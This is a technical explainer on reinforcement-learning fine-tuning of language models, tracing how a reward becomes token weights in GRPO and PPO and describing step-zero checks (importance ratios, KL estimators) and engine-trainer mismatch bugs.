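# End-to-end checks that a policy update follows the intended reward

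## How does a reward change a model's weights, and where can the link break?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on scores instead of worked examples. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use RL to fine-tune a model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, and the reward function gives each answer a numerical score. That function is sometimes a second model trained on human preferences, but it is often a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests on generated code.

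Even a reward function that measures the right thing only returns a number, and a long chain of software has to use that number to update the model's weights. A bug in the chain makes the model train on something other than its reward. The program usually doesn't crash, and the training charts can look normal. In *Lecture 4*, on implementing RL for language models, Lambert ranks silent bugs of this kind as the hardest in the field, above errors in the mathematics.

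### One update, from the prompt to the new weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer ID. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In RL, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as this probability distribution.

This section uses one small example for every stage. The policy receives an arithmetic question and writes four answers of 100 tokens each, one of which is correct.

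Large training systems usually split the work between a rollout engine, which samples text quickly, and a trainer, which computes gradients and changes the weights. A rollout is one response, or one whole conversation if the model is an agent that uses tools. For each token it samples, the engine records the log of the probability the token had at that moment. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the loop in six stages and says this record is easy to miss because it isn't used until the loss, three stages later.

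Next, the software turns the tokens back into text and passes it to the reward function, which returns 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

A bare score is hard to act on. A 1 means little on a question that the policy always gets right, and a good deal on one that it nearly always gets wrong. So the trainer subtracts a baseline from the reward, and the result is the advantage: positive means make this response more likely, negative means less likely. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind most early work with human preferences, the baseline comes from a second neural network that predicts the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues got rid of that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Their group baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, and they also divide by the standard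 deviation of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.732, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.577. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, including the many that did not affect whether the answer was right.

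Computing these figures in code may give different values, because 0.433 comes from dividing the squared deviations by four, the group size, while PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by three. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the GRPO source code in the popular TRL library, uses the default, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of about 1.5 and −0.5. Lambert's slides use one convention in the formula and the other in the code. The gap is a constant factor for a given group size, 13% here and under 1% with the 64 answers per question that Shao and colleagues sampled. It is probably harmless, but a test that compares numbers has to use the same convention as the code.

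The trainer now joins the prompt and answer into one sequence and runs the model over it to compute a new probability for each token. Only tokens that the policy wrote should contribute to the gradient. A loss mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per token, keeps the answer and excludes the prompt, the padding that brings sequences to equal length and, for agents, tool outputs.

The trainer computes a single number, the loss, from the log-probabilities, the advantages and the mask. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and the optimiser moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. This changes the policy only inside the trainer. The rollout engine has its own copy of the weights and keeps sampling from the old policy until software copies the new weights across. Verma counts this copying as a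 hidden seventh stage and treats it as part of the algorithm rather than as bookkeeping.

### How the reward enters the gradient

Training should raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(q,o)$$

where θ stands for the weights, q for the prompt, o for a possible answer, π_θ(o | q) for the probability that the policy writes that answer, and R for the reward. For any probability, ∇π = π ∇log π, and this turns the gradient into an average over answers that the policy itself samples:

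$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

R appears here without a derivative, so a unit test can serve as a reward even though gradients cannot pass through it. But this also means the calculation still runs if the software substitutes a different number for the reward, because the reward enters the gradient only as a multiplier.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and an advantage makes for a less noisy estimate than a raw reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, accordingly give the policy gradient token by token:

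$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

For a language model, s_t is the prompt plus all tokens before position t, a_t is the token sampled at that position, Â_t is its advantage, and Ê_t is the average over the tokens in the batch. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes this token more likely in this context. Multiplying the gradient by the advantage scales the step, and a negative advantage reverses its direction.

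Sampling is slow, so trainers often take several steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO handle this with the importance ratio and with clipping. With the loss mask written in, the GRPO loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_t m_{i,t}\Big[\min\big(\hat A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat A_i\,\bar\rho_{i,t}\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

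$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}(\theta)}{p_{i,t}(\theta_{\text{old}})},\qquad p_{i,t}(\theta)=\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

G is the number of answers to the prompt, o_{i,t} is the token at position t in answer i, and o_{i,<t} is the tokens before it. The mask value m is one or zero, and p is the probability of the sampled token under the weights in brackets. The importance ratio ρ is the current policy's probability of the sampled token divided by its probability under θ_old, the weights that the trainer assumes generated the answer. The clipped ratio, ρ with a bar, equals ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the nearer limit outside that range; ε is often 0.2. D estimates the distance from a reference model, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises that distance. The loss starts with a minus sign because optimisers minimise.

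When a token's advantage is positive, each step raises the token's probability. Once the ratio ρ passes 1.2, the clipped term is the smaller of the two. That term is constant, so its gradient is zero and the objective no longer favors raising the probability further. If ρ has instead dropped below 0.8, the unclipped term is smaller and its gradient still raises the probability. A negative advantage reverses these effects, so the gradient is zero when ρ is below 0.8. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and −0.39, worse than random, with neither clipping nor any other penalty. Lambert adds that clipping has no effect when the trainer takes only one step per batch, because the ratio then stays at one.

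As long as clipping does not act on a token, the reward part of the loss amounts to one number per token, the token weight, which multiplies the gradient of that token's log-probability:

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{m_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i}{G\sum_t m_{i,t}}$$

Before any weight has changed, ρ should be 1, so each token of the right answer has a token weight of 1.732 / 400 = 0.00433, and each token of a wrong answer has −0.00144. Every step between the reward function and the gradient serves to produce these token weights. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the gradient coefficient, to describe different training methods in the same terms. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written examples, the coefficient is 1 for every token, and there is no reward that could be lost before the gradient is computed.

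The loss above divides by each answer's own length, so a token in a 50-token answer weighs twice as much as it would in a 100-token one. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for the TRL code, describes two alternatives, which divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch or by a fixed constant. The example uses answers of equal length so that the three methods differ at most by a common factor.

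### Two KL divergences

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and in RL fine-tuning it is always worth checking which two are being compared. walkinglabs' *Appendix A*, a debugging guide for RL training, has a single table row for the distance between the new policy and the "old/reference policy", which combines two different comparisons: new policy with old policy, and new policy with reference policy.

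KL to the sampling policy measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the current batch of rollouts. It resets to about zero with each new batch. In one of Schulman and colleagues' control tasks, it reached about 0.02 after the first round of updates.

KL to the reference model tells how far the policy has drifted over the whole run. The reference is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before RL, although the iterative version of GRPO replaces it from time to time with the current policy. The term D in the loss belongs to this comparison. Shao and colleagues estimate it for each token as

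$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

with both probabilities taken at the sampled token. The estimate is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. They set β to 0.04.

The older PPO recipe subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead, so the advantage depends only on the rewards and is much easier to check by hand. Many current GRPO runs omit the penalty. Hugging Face documents zero as TRL's default for β, the penalty's coefficient, and when β is zero, TRL doesn't log the KL to the reference.

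### Six faults

Each stage can fail in its own way. The table lists one possible fault for each main link and its effect on the four answers.

| Link | Fault | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to trainer | Wrong tokens | The advantage of 1.732 multiplies log-probabilities of tokens that the policy never drew |
| Rewards to answers | Shuffled rewards | A wrong answer gets 1.732 and the right one gets −0.577 |
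| Advantage and loss | Wrong sign | The right answer becomes less likely and the wrong ones more likely |
| Loss mask | Wrong mask | Prompt, padding or tool output counts as the policy's own writing |
| Averaging and gradient sums | Wrong scale | Some or all token weights come out too large or too small |
| Trainer to rollout engine | Weights never copied | The engine keeps sampling from the old policy |

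Tokens can be wrong when software converts sampled tokens to text and then encodes the text again, because the second encoding may not produce the same tokens. Even competent people make sign errors, as OpenAI did in a language-model fine-tuning run in 2019.

A mistake about order is enough to shuffle rewards or advantages among the answers. GRPO code typically holds the rewards in one flat list and cuts it into rows of G, which assumes that the answers to a prompt are next to each other. In Hugging Face's code, each process also gathers the rewards from all the others, computes the advantages, and keeps the slice for its own answers. If that slice were off by one place, every answer would get its neighbour's advantage, but the advantages across the batch would still have the right mean and spread.

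A mask can also be off by one position. The model's output at position t predicts token t + 1, so the mask has to shift to match. Without the shift, the loss omits the first token of the answer and includes whatever follows the last one. Another error is to include prompt tokens in the loss, which Lambert puts at the top of a list of common silent bugs. In the running example, all four sequences begin with the same prompt, so its tokens have the same gradient in each, with weights proportional to 1.732, −0.577, −0.577 and −0.577. These weights add up to zero, so the prompt tokens contribute no net gradient in the first step. However, the prompt's length now counts in the denominator, which shrinks every token weight. If the answers had different lengths, the prompt gradients would not cancel.

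Multiplying every token weight by ten changes little under Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Uneven errors can do more damage. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) documents one in DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training. When a batch is too large for memory, a trainer splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. If the optimiser's data was kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card, DeepSpeed copied over only the first micro-batch's gradient, so the rest never reached the optimiser. The researchers found the bug in supervised fine-tuning, but RL trainers share the same optimiser code. If each of the four answers were its own micro-batch, the policy would learn from only one of them.

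If the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities instead of using the engine's record, the loss calculation won't reveal a failure to copy the weights to the engine. The trainer is comparing its own weights with themselves, so the ratio is one whichever policy wrote the answers. With the engine's record, a ratio other than one still doesn't prove that the copy failed, because the two programs can give slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights.

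### Why reward tests and reward curves settle so little

A test of the reward function gives it a text and compares the score with the expected one. In all six rows of the table, the function receives the same four texts and correctly returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The faults affect the tokens on their way to the trainer, or the scores after the function has returned them, so more thorough tests of the function would not catch them.

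The reward curve comes from the whole running system, but it can miss many faults in the update. Each point is an average of scores taken before the advantage, the mask and the loss are applied, so the first batch shows a reward of 0.25 with or without any of the six faults. A fault shows up in later batches only if it changes what the policy learns enough to be visible above the noise. A reversed sign usually will, and so will weights that never reach the engine. Many other faults leave an update that points roughly the right way. A policy that learns from only one answer in four still learns, and its curve still rises, perhaps more slowly than it should. Detecting that slowdown requires a correct run for comparison.

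*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL's GRPO code. When correcting the KL term, one line used an average over the sequence in place of each token's importance ratio. By Bajaj's account, the loss fell and the policy seemed to improve while the gradients were wrong, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification. Few runs may have been affected, since the correction is optional and does nothing when β is zero. Bajaj concludes that no measurement during training could have exposed the bug without an outside specification. The usual charts could not have exposed it, but the formula is itself a specification, and a person can work out the expected gradient coefficients by hand for four short answers. The calculation would need a policy that has already moved away from the reference, because at the start of a run the two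 are equal, the KL term is zero, and the bug has no effect.

A flat reward curve can also be misleading. One of Verma's first runs stayed at a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, although there was no bug. The task was too hard, so every answer in every group failed, and when all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero. Later, a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics had zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps. The run looked so broken that the team decided to kill it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

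All these cases lack a right answer to compare with. An end-to-end check is a run or measurement whose correct result the tester knows in advance, and whose result depends on the whole path from reward to weights. A unit test of the reward function has a known result but doesn't qualify because it tests only one link. An ordinary training run uses every link, but nobody knows what curve a correct pipeline would have produced for that model on that data. Verma recommends a short supervised run before any RL, and reports one in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps. This is a quick way to find a malformed dataset or a broken tokeniser, but it isn't an end-to-end check because it doesn't use a reward, advantage or importance ratio.

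Individual checks cover different amounts of the whole path. For instance, a measurement on the first batch cannot show whether new weights would arrive, because it is taken before the trainer has any to send.

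## What must hold before the first update?

Before the first update, no gradient has changed the weights, so the formulas alone determine the values of several quantities that later drift during training. Checking them takes one batch of rollouts and one pass through the trainer.

The checks apply at step zero, the first minibatch of the first update. A minibatch is the part of a batch that the trainer uses for one optimiser step.

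### Four values that follow from unchanged weights

At step zero, the current weights θ and the old weights θ_old are the same, so the importance ratio ρ is 1 on every token.

The KL divergence between the current policy and the sampling policy is also zero because the two are identical. The clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio lies outside the clipping band, is zero because every ratio is 1, which is inside the band. The KL to the reference model is zero if the reference is a copy of the run's starting weights. It starts above zero if the run resumes from a later checkpoint or uses a different model as its reference.

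With the usual ε of 0.2, a clip fraction of zero is weak evidence that the ratios are 1, since it would also be zero if every ratio were 0.9. The two KL values are more sensitive, but they tend to have similar names in charts. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists `objective/kl` for the KL to the reference model and `policy/approxkl_avg` for the KL between consecutive policies.

The ratios should be exactly one only in the first minibatch. Suppose the trainer splits a batch into four minibatches and takes an optimiser step after each. By the second minibatch the weights have changed, but the old log-probabilities still describe the policy before the change, so the ratios should no longer be exactly one. If they are, the optimiser step probably did nothing, perhaps because a warm-up schedule began with a learning rate of zero. According to Hugging Face, a TRL run updates the weights more than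 once on a single batch of rollouts if it is set to take several optimiser steps per batch or to make several passes over it. All the micro-batches of the first step still belong to step zero, because the weights don't change between them.

If a trainer averages the ratio over all four minibatches and plots one figure for the first update, a correct run may show a small deviation from 1. The test should use the ratio from the first minibatch, or a configuration with one optimiser step per batch.

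### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

An exact KL between two policies needs their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. Trainers usually keep only the log-probability of the token that the engine sampled, and estimate the KL from that. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares several such estimators. For samples from a distribution q, and with r = p/q, two of them are

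$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r$$

Here q is the sampling policy and p is the current one, so r is the importance ratio. The penalty D in the GRPO loss is also k3, but there p is the reference model and q is the current policy.

| Ratio | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1054 | 0.0054 |
| 1.111 | −0.1054 | 0.0058 |

Both estimators give the true KL when averaged over enough samples. But a single k1 value is positive when the current policy gives the token less probability than the sampling policy did, and negative when it gives more. Two tokens with ratios of 0.9 and 1.111 therefore have an average k1 of zero, although neither ratio is one. Values of k3 can't cancel this way because k3 is never negative, since log r is never larger than r − 1. The average k3 for the same two tokens is 0.0056.

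Schulman measured the noise in the KL estimators k1 and k3 on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. If the 400 tokens in the running example were independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the average would be 100% of the true KL for k1 and about 7% for k3.

The average ratio has a worse problem, which is that the expected value of p/q over samples from q is 1 for any p, because the sum of q × p/q is the sum of p. If the engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the trainer gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, which still average to 1. Hugging Face advises PPO users that the mean ratio should float around 1.0. That is reasonable for spotting updates that are far too large, but a mean of 1 at step zero doesn't establish that the individual ratios are 1. A better measurement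 is the largest absolute value of log ρ over all the tokens, which should be zero.

The signed estimator, k1, is still useful because it is better than k3 at detecting a tiny bias that all tokens share. If every ratio is 0.99996, k1 is 0.00004, while k3 is less than a billionth, because for small shifts k3 grows with the square of the shift. k3 is better at detecting differences that go in both directions. Logging both adds almost no overhead.

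### Why the loss can be zero when the gradient is not

At step zero, a correct pipeline can report a loss of zero on a batch it can learn from, which can confuse people who check the loss first. In the running example, the four advantages are 1.732, −0.577, −0.577 and −0.577, which add up to zero. With every ratio at one and no KL penalty, the loss is minus the average advantage, so it is also zero.

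The gradient doesn't vanish, because each advantage multiplies a different vector. To see this with numbers, reduce the policy to a single adjustable parameter z, with the probability of a right answer given by the logistic function of z and currently equal to 0.25. Raising z increases the log-probability of the right answer at a rate of 0.75 and changes that of a wrong answer at a rate of −0.25. The gradient of the loss is then

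$$-\tfrac14\big[1.732\times0.75+3\times(-0.577)\times(-0.25)\big]=-0.433$$

The optimiser moves against the gradient, so z rises and the right answer becomes more likely, all from a loss of exactly zero.

A reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* examines a run whose logged loss looked like zero throughout, although its gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12. The run used a KL penalty with β = 0.04 and ended with a KL to the reference of 0.00055. Multiplying the two gives 0.000022, almost exactly the final training loss, so nearly all of the loss came from the penalty rather than the reward part.

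This cancellation depends on how the trainer averages. If the right answer has 50 tokens and the wrong ones have 100 each, dividing by each answer's own length still gives zero. But Hugging Face gives TRL's main GRPO loss as an average over all the tokens in the group, and then the longer answers count for more:

$$-\frac{50\times1.732-300\times0.577}{350}=0.247$$

If the right answer had 200 tokens instead, the loss would be −0.346. The sign changes only because the relative lengths of the answers changed, not because the policy is doing better or worse. A tester who knows the rewards, the lengths and the averaging rule can calculate the expected loss by hand and compare it with the logged value. The tester can safely expect the loss to start at zero only when the KL penalty is zero and either the answers have equal lengths or the loss is averaged by answer.

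### The empty pass

A ratio of one is evidence only if the two probabilities come from separate computations, and often they don't. By default TRL takes one optimiser step per batch. In Hugging Face's formula for that case, the loss divides each token's probability by a detached copy of itself, meaning a copy that backpropagation treats as a constant:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\big[\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\big]_{\text{no grad}}}$$

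This is a valid way to write the loss, since its gradient is still the gradient of the log-probability. But the code defines the ratio so that it equals 1 for any policy and any tokens, including tokens the policy never sampled, so a check that the ratio is 1 will always pass. The GRPO code in EasyDeL, a training library built on JAX, defines the ratio the same way when a batch arrives without old log-probabilities.

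Other trainers recompute the old log-probabilities before the update, so at step zero the check compares the trainer with itself. This comparison can still catch errors. In August 2025 sahilpatelsp, a contributor to the RL library verl, reported that two passes over the same batch gave different log-probabilities in the trainer. The fix sets the old values equal to the current ones whenever training is on-policy, meaning that the policy being updated is the one that wrote the answers. This removed the numerical noise from the loss, but it also made the ratio one by construction, so the ratio can no longer show that two passes disagree.

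Neither method uses the log-probabilities that the rollout engine recorded, so neither can detect a fault in the engine. *Debugging*, a guide for users of the slime training framework, describes such a fault in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised sub-networks. If a configuration list omits the layer that chooses the sub-networks, slime compresses that layer's weights to four bits before sending them to the engine. The engine isn't set up to load the compressed weights, so it silently skips them and the layer is left as zeros, while the trainer's ratio stays at one.

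To see where the information is, it helps to write the full ratio between the trainer's current policy and the engine's as a product:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{engine}}_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\theta}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{engine}}_{\text{old}}}$$

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first factor the update ratio and the second the mismatch ratio. At step zero the update ratio is one because the policy's weights have not changed. The mismatch ratio is the one worth measuring because it depends on the tokens, context and weights that each program actually used.

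For each sampled token, the check compares the log-probability that the engine recorded when it drew the token with the log-probability that the trainer computes for the same token ID in the same context, before any update. Both must use the same sampling temperature. Step zero is a convenient time to do this because the trainer still has the old weights. In asynchronous systems, the trainer keeps updating while the engine samples, so it may no longer have those weights when the rollouts arrive. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) describes how developers then substitute a later version of the policy, which mixes the two factors.

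In verl, a setting determines which comparison the loss makes. Li's *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* describes a decoupled mode, in which the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities, and a bypass mode, which uses the ones the engine recorded. The PPO ratio at step zero is the update ratio in decoupled mode and the full ratio in bypass mode, so it can be informative in bypass mode but carry almost no information in decoupled mode. Bypass mode is also faster because it skips the recomputation, which takes about 20% of the time per step for image models, according to verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)*.

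Even a metric built to compare the two programs can fail to detect a difference between them. szrlee (2025) found that verl's mismatch metrics compared the old log-probabilities with the engine's record even in bypass mode, where the two are identical by definition, so the KL was near zero and the ratios were near 1.0 regardless of how the policy had changed. The corrected code compares the engine's record with the current policy.

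verl now logs several statistics of this comparison at every step. The ones listed in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) include the k1 average and the average squared ratio minus one. The squared measure catches the earlier two-token example: the ratios 1.8 and 0.2 average to one, but the average of their squares is 1.64, so the statistic is 0.64 instead of zero.

Adding 0.1 to each log-probability in the engine's record and running step zero again shows what a given chart compares. If the chart compares the trainer with the engine, the ratio drops by about 10%. If the ratio doesn't change, the chart isn't using the engine's record.

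### The checks in use

The ratio test is older than RL on language models. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2022 ICLR Blog Track guide to PPO for games and simulated robots, recommends checking that the ratio is one throughout the first minibatch of the first pass over the data. Any other value means that the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities used in sampling. PPO code of that period saved log-probabilities while acting, so the test was a real comparison, and the same program acted and trained, so it was reasonable to expect an exact match. When separate programs sample and train, the test may not be a real comparison, and an exact match may be too much to expect. A later section covers how much disagreement is acceptable.

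slime's guide and vime's *Debugging*, its counterpart for a framework that uses a different rollout engine, contain almost the same checklist. At the first training step, the log-probabilities of the policy and of the reference model should be exactly equal, giving a KL of zero. When they aren't, the usual cause is a GPU routine that gives slightly different results each time it runs. With one training step per batch of rollouts, the KL should again be zero and the gradient norm small.

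The two guides list only causes in the trainer's own libraries for a nonzero KL, so the trainer probably computes both sides of the comparison. If so, a KL of zero shows that the policy and the reference loaded the same weights and that the trainer is repeatable, but it does not test the engine. The guides also give no number for a "small" gradient norm. The norm depends on the model, the batch and the averaging rule, so it is most informative when compared with the norm from a run known to work.

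Another item on the same checklist does test the tokens. The log-probabilities should be small in magnitude, and an average magnitude above 1 is a warning sign. An average log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 per token. A policy usually gives fairly high probability to text it has just written, so a large magnitude can mean that the trainer is reading different text from what the engine sampled, for instance because of a wrong chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation). Both frameworks can also save and replay rollouts, so a developer can repeat step zero on identical tokens while changing one setting in the trainer.

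verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* documents a case in which step-zero readings exposed a real fault. verl-omni trains image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. The intermediate pictures, called latents, play the part that sampled tokens play in text. At the first step the mean ratio was consistently below one, at about 0.99996, and all the clipping was on the lower side.

The sampler had computed each latent's probability at 32-bit precision and then rounded the latent to a 16-bit format before storing it. The trainer therefore scored a slightly different latent from the one the sampler had drawn. Rounding errors go up as often as down, but a small random shift moves a draw from a bell curve away from the centre on average, which lowers its log-probability. That probably explains why the error was biased in one direction. Storing the latents at 32 bits fixed it.

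| First-step reading | Trainer and sampler, before the fix | Trainer and sampler, after | Trainer and itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL to the sampling policy | 0.000036 | 0.000033 | 0.000001 |
| Clip fraction | 12% | 9% | 1% |

The fix removed only about a twelfth of the KL, and verl-omni attributes the rest to the different attention code in the two programs. So the direction of the error was much stronger evidence of a bug than its size. The clipping band must have been far narrower than the 0.2 usual for text, because if 12% of the ratios had been below 0.8, they alone would have added about 0.003 to the KL, more than 70 times the reported figure. With a band of 0.2, the clip fraction would not have revealed the fault. Comparing the trainer with itself would not have revealed it either, since both passes read the same rounded latents.

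Another fault on the same page came from position encoding, which tells a model where each token is in the sequence. The sampler based the encoding on the number of real tokens in the prompt, such as 200, while the trainer used the padded length, such as 1,058. The KL was too high at the first step, and storing the latents at 32 bits didn't lower it. The recommended check is to run two sampling modes with otherwise identical settings and compare their KL at the first step.

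### Reward sign, order and scale

Some faults, such as the TRL bug that Bajaj describes, stay hidden at step zero because the quantities they confuse are still equal. Faults in the reward don't show up either, because the ratio and both KL values depend only on log-probabilities, and the clip fraction is zero whenever every ratio is one. A trainer could reverse the sign of every advantage, assign the advantages to the wrong answers or multiply them all by ten without changing any of these four values. In the running example, the loss wouldn't change either, because the four advantages would still add up to zero.

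The gradient norm is a poor guide to whether the rewards are correct, even though it depends on them. In the one-parameter example, the correct gradient is −0.433. Reversing the sign gives 0.433, which has the same norm but makes the right answer less likely. Swapping the advantages of the right answer and a wrong answer gives 0.144, which also has the wrong sign and would easily be taken for an ordinary small gradient. Multiplying the advantages by ten gives −4.33, which looks suspicious only to someone who already knows the correct value.

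## How close to one must the ratio be when two engines compute it?

The step-zero ratio is exactly one only if the rollout engine and the trainer agree to the last bit, and in most installations they don't. A tester therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. The quantity to measure is the gap in log-probability on each sampled token, with the same weights in both programs:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi^{\text{engine}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

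This gap is the logarithm of the mismatch ratio. A gap of 0.05 means the trainer gives the token about 5% more probability than the engine did, and a gap of 1 means 2.7 times as much.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format that has no value between 2 and 3. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds back to 2, and the same happens with the second 0.5, so the total is 2.

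Each layer of a language model adds up thousands of products, and the two engines rarely add them in the same order. They often use different kernels, which are the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. A kernel may also divide its work differently depending on the batch size, so an answer's log-probabilities can depend on what else is in the batch. Splitting a layer across several GPUs can add another sum, over the partial results.

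NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes a case in which a difference in batch size alone moved the ratio away from one. The trainer computed the old log-probabilities with one batch size and the current ones with another. When the developers made the sizes equal, the ratio became exactly one.

The number format determines how large each rounding error is. Most trainers use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. In FP16, which also uses 16 bits, the next number is 1.00098, but the format covers a much smaller range of magnitudes. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference without training anything in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each question in two sets of competition problems, and the trainer recomputed the answers' probabilities with the same weights. For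 whole answers, where the token gaps add up, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. In BF16 it also got worse as answers got longer. Some growth is expected because, if token gaps were independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, their sum over 10,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 2, which changes the probability of the whole answer by a factor of about seven.

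Mixture-of-experts models have larger gaps because each layer sends a token only to the experts with the highest scores. When two scores are close, a tiny rounding error can swap one expert for another, and the output changes sharply. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that the two engines chose different experts in 3.7 of 24 layers on average, and agreed in all 24 at only 8% of positions. The paper also compares this model with a dense one, which uses all its weights on every token. The figures below describe absolute log-probability gaps over the 256 most likely tokens at each of 6,000 positions, except the standard deviation, which is of the signed gaps.

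| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.312 | 2.062 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest gap | 1.00 | 10.47 |

Expert choice explains only part of the difference. Where both programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers, the standard deviation was still 0.240, three times that of the dense model, perhaps because the programs had chosen different experts earlier in the text.

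The gap also depends on how confident the policy is. If p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the mismatch ratio is

$$p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

An ε of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.32 when p is 0.5, but only 1.006 when p is 0.99. In the mixture-of-experts model, the spread of ε hardly changed with confidence, while the typical gap fell from 0.115 on tokens with probability below 0.5 to 0.00001 on tokens above 0.999. So if training makes a policy more confident, the average gap can shrink even if neither engine has become more accurate.

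### Rounding error as a cause of collapse

Showing that these gaps harm training is harder than measuring them, because a collapsing run usually has several possible causes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the cause with VeXact, a rollout engine whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the trainer's own model code and kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size. The researchers could then compare the same training run with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used rollout engine. They began with REINFORCE, which takes one gradient step per batch and has no clipping, so that nothing in the algorithm could mask the effect.

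On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, at least with this model and these settings.

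The average gap was a poor warning of large mismatches between the engine and the trainer. In a GRPO run on a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, the mean absolute gap was small in every batch, but the largest gap came close to 1.0. In one traced sentence, the engine wrote "The problem states that", while the trainer's most likely token after "states" was a colon and a line break.

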